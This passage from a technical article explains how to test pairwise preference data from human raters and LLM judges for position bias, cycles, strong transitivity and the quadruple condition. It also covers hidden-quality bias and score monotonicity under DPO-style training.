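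The swap requires no extra comparisons if the designer randomizes the order from the start, because she can simply count how often the answer on the left wins. If it wins 55% of the time, about 780 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% level.

Showing each pair equally often in both orders can repair the damage. Suppose being on the left adds δ to an answer's apparent lead. If A's true lead is d, its average win rate over the two orders is

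G(d) = [F(d + δ) + F(d − δ)]/2.

G never decreases, and G(−d) = 1 − G(d), so G is a valid link. If δ is the same for every pair, reading (a) still holds with G in place of F. If δ varies between pairs, the average still favors the better answer, but the frequencies no longer show which gap is larger.

### How many answers reveal a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6. No utilities can produce this pattern, even if every pair has its own link, because A would have to have a higher utility than B, B than C, and C than A.

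With one answer per pair, the cycle is almost impossible to detect. The three answers form a cycle if they all follow the majority or all go against it, which happens 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28% of the time. Three equally good outputs produce a cycle 25% of the time. Three outputs with a true order, where the better one wins each comparison 60% of the time, produce a cycle 24% of the time.

A cycle in the majorities over many answers isn't enough to reject transitivity either, because if the three outputs are equally good, such a cycle appears about a quarter of the time, however many answers the designer collects. She has to show that each of the three win rates in the cycle is above one half. If transitivity holds, at least one is one half or lower, so requiring all three to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% or less.

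| Win rate in each pair of the cycle | Answers per pair for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | about 1,000 |
| 0.6 | about 250 |
| 0.7 | about 60 |

For the cycle with win rates of 0.6, the designer therefore needs about 750 answers in total, or 250 per pair, and detects the cycle if each winner gets at least 139 wins. With 100 answers per pair, she would detect it 24% of the time. These figures assume that she chose the three outputs in advance. Twenty outputs form 1,140 triples, and the most suspicious of them will often look like a cycle by chance. To avoid being misled, she can use half the answers to find a suspicious triple and the other half to test it.

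Failing to find a cycle does not show that there is none. The test in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead takes as its null hypothesis that transitivity fails somewhere, and rejects it only if the data are hard to reconcile with a failure in any triple. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and A beats C in exactly 60% of the answers collected, the test statistic is 0.0403 times the number of answers per pair, and it passes the 5% threshold of 4.23 at about 105 answers per pair.

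The threshold is the same for any number of outputs, but a single triple with close pairs can keep the test from confirming transitivity. In Toyoda's 2,000 simulated runs on a cycle with three win rates of 0.6, the test never wrongly declared the data transitive. The test requires the same number of answers for every pair. It confirms only that majorities are transitive, and Toyoda leaves a similar test for strong stochastic transitivity to future work.

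### What a cycle shows about a person

Tversky argued in 1969 that inconsistency alone cannot explain a violation of this kind, since a person who makes random mistakes still picks the better option more often than not. But a person whose order of preference changes from day to day can also produce a cycle. In any order, at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" are true, so her three win rates can add up to at most 2. She could therefore have a consistent order every time she answers if all three win rates are 0.6, which add up to 1.8, but not if they are all 0.7, which add up to 2.1.

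The distinction matters for old experiments too. Regenwetter and Dana found that data from many studies designed to produce intransitive choices are consistent with transitive preferences.

A stable cycle can arise when a rater counts advantages. Suppose she prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of accuracy, brevity and tone. Answer A ranks first, second and third on these, B ranks third, first and second, and C ranks second, third and first. Then B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B. Each choice is sensible, but giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce all three choices.

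### Similar options and decoys

Violations of strong stochastic transitivity are more common than majority cycles, and the best-known cause is similarity between options. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) collects several examples. In the table, strong transitivity requires the last figure to be at least as high as both of the others.

| Task | First over second | Second over third | First over third |
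|---|---|---|---|
| Prison inmates pick the larger rectangle (Tversky and Russo, 1969) | 85% | 50% | 67% |
| Students choose between lotteries (Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, 2012) | 95% | 50% | 78% |
| Female túngara frogs choose between mating calls (Lea and Ryan, 2015) | 63% | 84% | 69% |

The second and third rectangles had equal areas, and the first was slightly larger. The inmates noticed the difference more often when the two shapes were similar. The first lottery was a decoy that improved on the second in every respect, so nearly everyone saw that it was better. The third lottery offered a different mix of risk and prize, which made the comparison harder.

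Tversky and Russo also proved an equivalence that makes such failures easier to find. Simple scalability, the assumption that each output has a utility and that raising it always raises the output's chance against every rival, is equivalent to a condition called independence. Under independence, if a beats c at least as often as b does, then a must also beat every other rival at least as often as b does. *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I* (Ryan, 2016) gives a proof. A designer can therefore rank outputs by their results against one rival, then against another, and check whether the rankings match. Strong transitivity is slightly weaker because it lets two outputs tie against one rival and differ against another, though they can never swap places.

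Ties like those in the first two rows make a violation hard to establish, because the designer can't show which of the tied items is better. A violation is easier to establish with choice frequencies like the frogs', where about 130 answers per pair give an 80% chance of showing both that the first item beats the second and that the second does better against the third than the first does.

He and Natenzon quote a 1992 review that found strong transitivity "frequently violated" and weaker conditions "often satisfied". But Ballinger and Wilcox, quoted earlier, found that strong transitivity usually holds. One likely explanation is that strong transitivity fails mainly when some pairs are much more alike than others, which is not the case in every experiment. It is often the case in chatbot data, where two answers from the same model can be nearly identical while another model's answer differs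 in structure and length.

Decoys also matter in best-of-n choices, where adding an option that is clearly worse than A can make A more popular. If raters judged each output on its own merits, a new option could only take picks away from the others. To test for this, the designer can show some raters A and B, and others A, B and a poor imitation of A. If A's share of picks is higher in the larger set, how often raters pick an output depends on the other options shown.

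### A fallback between (b) and (c)

All three rows of the table satisfy a weaker condition, moderate transitivity. If a beats b and b beats c, each more than half the time, then the frequency with which a beats c is higher than the smaller of those two frequencies, unless all three frequencies are equal. He and Natenzon prove that, for a finite set of options, this holds exactly when the choice probability is an increasing function of (u(a) − u(b))/d(a,b), where d behaves like a distance. This is the intermediate class mentioned earlier, in which comparisons differ in difficulty but not arbitrarily.

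The condition is still informative, because with five options it allows fewer than one in 17 of the orderings of choice frequencies that transitive majorities allow. The person in the earlier example chose A over C 99% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Reading (c) allows B to be better than A by any margin. Under moderate transitivity, if B is better, it must be chosen over A less than 60% of the time, because otherwise B would have to be chosen over C more than 60% of the time. A designer who can accept a small loss may therefore choose A.

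### The quadruple condition

The last check, the quadruple condition from Debreu's theorem, tests whether all pairs share one link. Its exact form assumes a strictly increasing link. A link with flat stretches can violate it through ties, so a designer who wants to rule out every shared monotone link needs strict differences in both comparisons, as in the table of checks.

Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, constructs a person who satisfies strong transitivity but fails this condition. Each option has a quality between 0 and 1, and the better option wins with probability 1/2 + q²g/2, where q is its quality and g is the gap. The person therefore notices differences between good options more easily than between poor ones. Suppose a, b, c and d have qualities of 1, 0.84, 0.5 and 0:

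| Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|
| a over b | 58.0% |
| c over d | 56.3% |
| a over c | 75.0% |
| b over d | 79.6% |

Under a shared link, the first two rows would imply that a beats c at least as often as b beats d, but the last two rows show that it beats c less often.

Detecting this violation would take nearly 10,000 answers per pair because the first two win rates are so close. The four cars discussed earlier violate the condition by 12.5 percentage points in each comparison, so about 170 answers per pair would detect the violation 80% of the time. A designer can therefore rule out large violations with a reasonable number of answers, but not small ones.

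*Empirical tests of stochastic binary choice models* (Pan, 2022) refuted reading (a) in experiments with repeated choices between pairs of gambles. Loomes and Sugden (1998) tested a related condition, that if both lotteries in a pair have the same chance of being replaced by a third, it should not matter what the third is. They firmly rejected it from their data, but Ryan points out that either the shared link or the assumption that people maximize average utility could be at fault. He proposes a separate test for the link. A person should choose a over a coin toss between a and b as often as she chooses the coin toss over b. If she passes this test but fails the other, the problem is more likely to be how she values lotteries.

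Tang and colleagues rejected the Bradley–Terry model for Chatbot Arena votes, but a shared link with a different shape could explain their result. It therefore doesn't show that any of these monotone conditions fails for chatbots.

### How common cycles are

Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, counted cycles in elections, ratings of jokes and a video game. In three of seven elections, the voters' rankings of candidates produced no cycles. The worst election had 18 cycles among 286 triples (6%). One hundred jokes produced 90 cycles among 161,700 triples (less than 0.1%). The characters in *Super Street Fighter IV* had the highest rate, with 476 cycles among 6,545 triples (7%). These counts come from pooled frequencies, with no test of whether chance could explain the cycles. Some of the cycles in the elections and joke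 ratings may come from disagreement between people.

Language models used as judges can be much less consistent. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models compare answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. They tried four sets of three chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, with the highest rate when the chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences changed when the two answers swapped places.

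For GPT-4-Turbo, judging every pair in both orders reduced intransitivity by 17% to 44% compared with assigning the order at random. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, judging both orders slightly increased intransitivity, because the two judgments often canceled out and left a near tie. Adding a checklist to the judge's instructions reduced intransitivity slightly, while asking the judge to reason first or allowing ties increased it. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the benefit of better prompts as limited, and instead removes intransitive preferences from the judge's training data.

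Xu and colleagues found that the cycles disappeared when they averaged over instructions, but they still reported a subtler failure. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, yet GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. This contradicts Bradley–Terry, which predicts that two tied models beat a third equally often. It is weak evidence against strong transitivity, which would allow the pattern if GPT-4-Turbo's true win rate against GPT-4o were 50.1%.

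In practice, the ranking depended on which model was the baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against a single opponent and repeated this with each model as the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. A round robin avoids this dependence, and its ranking agreed slightly better with human votes.

### Models that allow cycles

An analyst who finds cycles can fit a model that permits them. In Makhijani and Ugander's model, each item has three noisy attributes, and the item that is ahead on at least two of them wins. Among three models that allow cycles, theirs predicted the joke data best, with an error 32% lower than the next best, but the models differed little on the election data.

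They also prove that a common way of making such models easy to fit, using a log-concave likelihood, cannot work. If a likelihood is log-concave, its logarithm has no separate peaks, so an algorithm that keeps moving uphill will find the best fit. Suppose the probability that one item beats another is log-concave in the two items' parameters. Suppose also that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability more than one half. Average the parameters over the three comparisons. Log-concavity implies that the win probability at this average is at least the geometric mean of the three probabilities, which is more than one half. But A, B and C each appear once as the first item and once as the second, so the average describes an item compared with itself, for which the win probability must be exactly one half.

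Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, avoid the problem by giving each pair its own parameter and limiting the complexity of the whole table. They tested the model on matches it had not seen:

| Dataset | Bradley–Terry, correct predictions | Model without transitivity, correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, a strategy video game | 71.3% | 76.6% |
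| Professional men's tennis | 65.8% | 65.2% |

In the fitted StarCraft II model, 70% of triples violate transitivity, but Lee and Chen use a strict definition close to strong transitivity, so most of these violations need not be cycles. Their model also drops both transitivity and the additive structure of Bradley–Terry, so the gain may come from either change or both. Comparing their model with an isotonic fit would be a fairer test of monotonicity. Both datasets record contests between players, whose strategies can counter each other in ways that chatbot answers may not.

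### Answers that follow apparent quality

A rater can pass every check above and still mislead the designer. Let u be how good an answer is by the rater's own standards, and v how good it looks to her. If she picks A over B with probability F(v(A) − v(B)), her choices contain no cycles and satisfy both strong transitivity and the quadruple condition, even if v ranks answers differently from u, because v behaves like a utility function.

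A rater who cares about accuracy but can't see the errors gives the same responses as one who cares only about how well an answer reads, so no analysis of those responses can distinguish them. A monotone-robust protocol stays valid for every link in its class, but all its conclusions are about v. Changing the link can stretch or shrink the gaps in v, but it can't reverse their signs. With either a monotone-robust or a parametric protocol, if a worse answer looks better, collecting more comparisons only makes the designer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

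Suppose answer A is plain and correct, while answer B is polished but contains a dangerous error. Raters who miss the error find B better by 1 point, and those who notice it find A better by 5. If 30% notice, A wins only 30% of comparisons. Asking raters how much better their preferred answer is would help, because the average perceived lead is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 points in A's favor. But if nobody notices the error, asking this can't reveal it.

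Selecting the output that looks best makes the error larger. Suppose apparent quality is true quality plus an independent bias, and the two have the same standard deviation across a model's outputs. Then, on average, half of the apparent improvement from selection is real. If the bias has twice the standard deviation of true quality, only a fifth is real. Flattery is a likely source of such bias, since a user may rate an answer more highly because it praises her idea.

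Length is easier to measure. Xu and colleagues compared rankings by GPT-4-Turbo with a ranking based on human votes, before and after a statistical correction for answer length:

| Ranking method | Correlation without length correction | Correlation with length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against one baseline | 81.4% | 95.0% |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 96.4% |

Correcting for length improved agreement with the human ranking by at least 10 points, while replacing the single baseline with a round robin improved it by 4 points or less. This comparison is biased toward length correction because the human ranking had also been adjusted for style. Correcting for length also means assuming that longer answers don't deserve their extra credit. But a longer answer may be better because it is more complete, and the votes don't show how much of the credit to remove.

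### Changing what the rater knows

Remedies for hidden quality have to give the rater information she lacks. She can run the code she is judging, or check factual claims against the sources, a reference answer, or an expert's list of errors. To reduce the effect of length, the designer can cut both answers to a similar length before the comparison. To reduce the effect of flattery, the designer can ask someone other than the person being flattered. For advice, the designer can ask again after the user has acted on it.

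In the example with the dangerous error, if a note raises the share of raters who notice the error from 30% to 80%, A's win rate rises to 80%. The note changes what raters see and leaves the link unchanged. Notes also need checking, because a mistaken one moves raters in the wrong direction.

Two experiments can show whether raters need such help. In the first, the designer inserts a serious error into a good answer and asks raters to compare the two versions. The original should win by a wide margin. If it wins 95% of the time when the error is a typo but 55% when it is a wrong dose, the raters are missing the errors that matter most. In the second, the designer randomly divides raters into two groups and gives the notes to only one. About 170 answers per group give an 80% chance of detecting a change from 45% to 60% in an answer's win rate. Both experiments work because the designer adds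 information that ordinary comparisons lack.

### When a win lowers the winner's score

Even if raters respond perfectly, the learning algorithm can lower the score of an output they preferred. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a linear scoring model. Suppose the only feature of outputs a and b is length, with a at 100 words and b at 200. The score is w times the length in hundreds of words, and w starts at 0. When a beats b, the algorithm lowers w, say to −0.1, because the shorter output won. The scores become −0.1 for a and −0.2 for b. A third output c, which has a different feature, stays at 0, so a now ranks below c although nobody compared them.

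The gap between a and b did move in the right direction. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds for a broad class of methods that includes DPO. Giving a comparison slightly more weight never shrinks the winner's lead over the loser, provided that training has reached a well-defined minimum of the loss. The guarantee doesn't cover IPO, which pulls each lead toward a fixed target and can therefore shrink a lead that already exceeds it.

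The preferred answer's own score has no such guarantee. When Bareilles and colleagues trained six Llama models with DPO, the score of the preferred answer sometimes fell after an update, and the score of the rejected answer sometimes rose. A policy that lowers the probability of both answers must give more probability to others, which raters may never have seen. Raters who notice these reversals could also be tempted to misreport their preferences.

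A Bradley–Terry fit that gives each item its own score and applies a standard penalty to large scores never lowers an item's score after a win, but it can't score items that nobody has compared. Fageot and colleagues prove that some models avoid both problems, for example when each item belongs to one category and its score is the category's score plus an adjustment of its own. In their simulations with random features, adding a separate adjustment for each item also made it much less common for a win to lower an item's score. Language models have no comparable guarantee, so a developer should track the scores of preferred answers during training as well as the gaps between preferred and rejected answers.

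### What to do after a failed check

| Failed check | Response |
|---|---|
| Raters often change their answers | Collect more answers per pair, and don't treat a single answer as a fixed preference |
| The winner depends on the order | Show both orders equally often; replace a judge whose choices mostly follow position |
| Majorities form a cycle | Separate the answers by rater, then ask about accuracy, style and other qualities separately; if the cycle remains, report a voting winner instead of a ranking |
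| Strong transitivity fails | Compare the important pairs directly, and don't rank by win rate or by results against one baseline |
| The quadruple condition fails | Keep the order, but measure strength of preference with gap questions or another method that doesn't need a shared link |
| Adding an option raises another's share | Replace best-of-n choices with paired comparisons |
| Raters miss inserted errors | Give them tools, sources or notes, and repeat the affected comparisons |
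| Wins lower the winner's score | Add a separate adjustment for each item, or use the model only to compare answers similar to those in its training data |

A designer who can run only one extra experiment should insert known errors into answers and check whether raters notice them. If raters violate strong transitivity, she can still learn which of two answers they prefer by having them compare the two directly. But if they can't see the errors, even that comparison may favor the worse answer.
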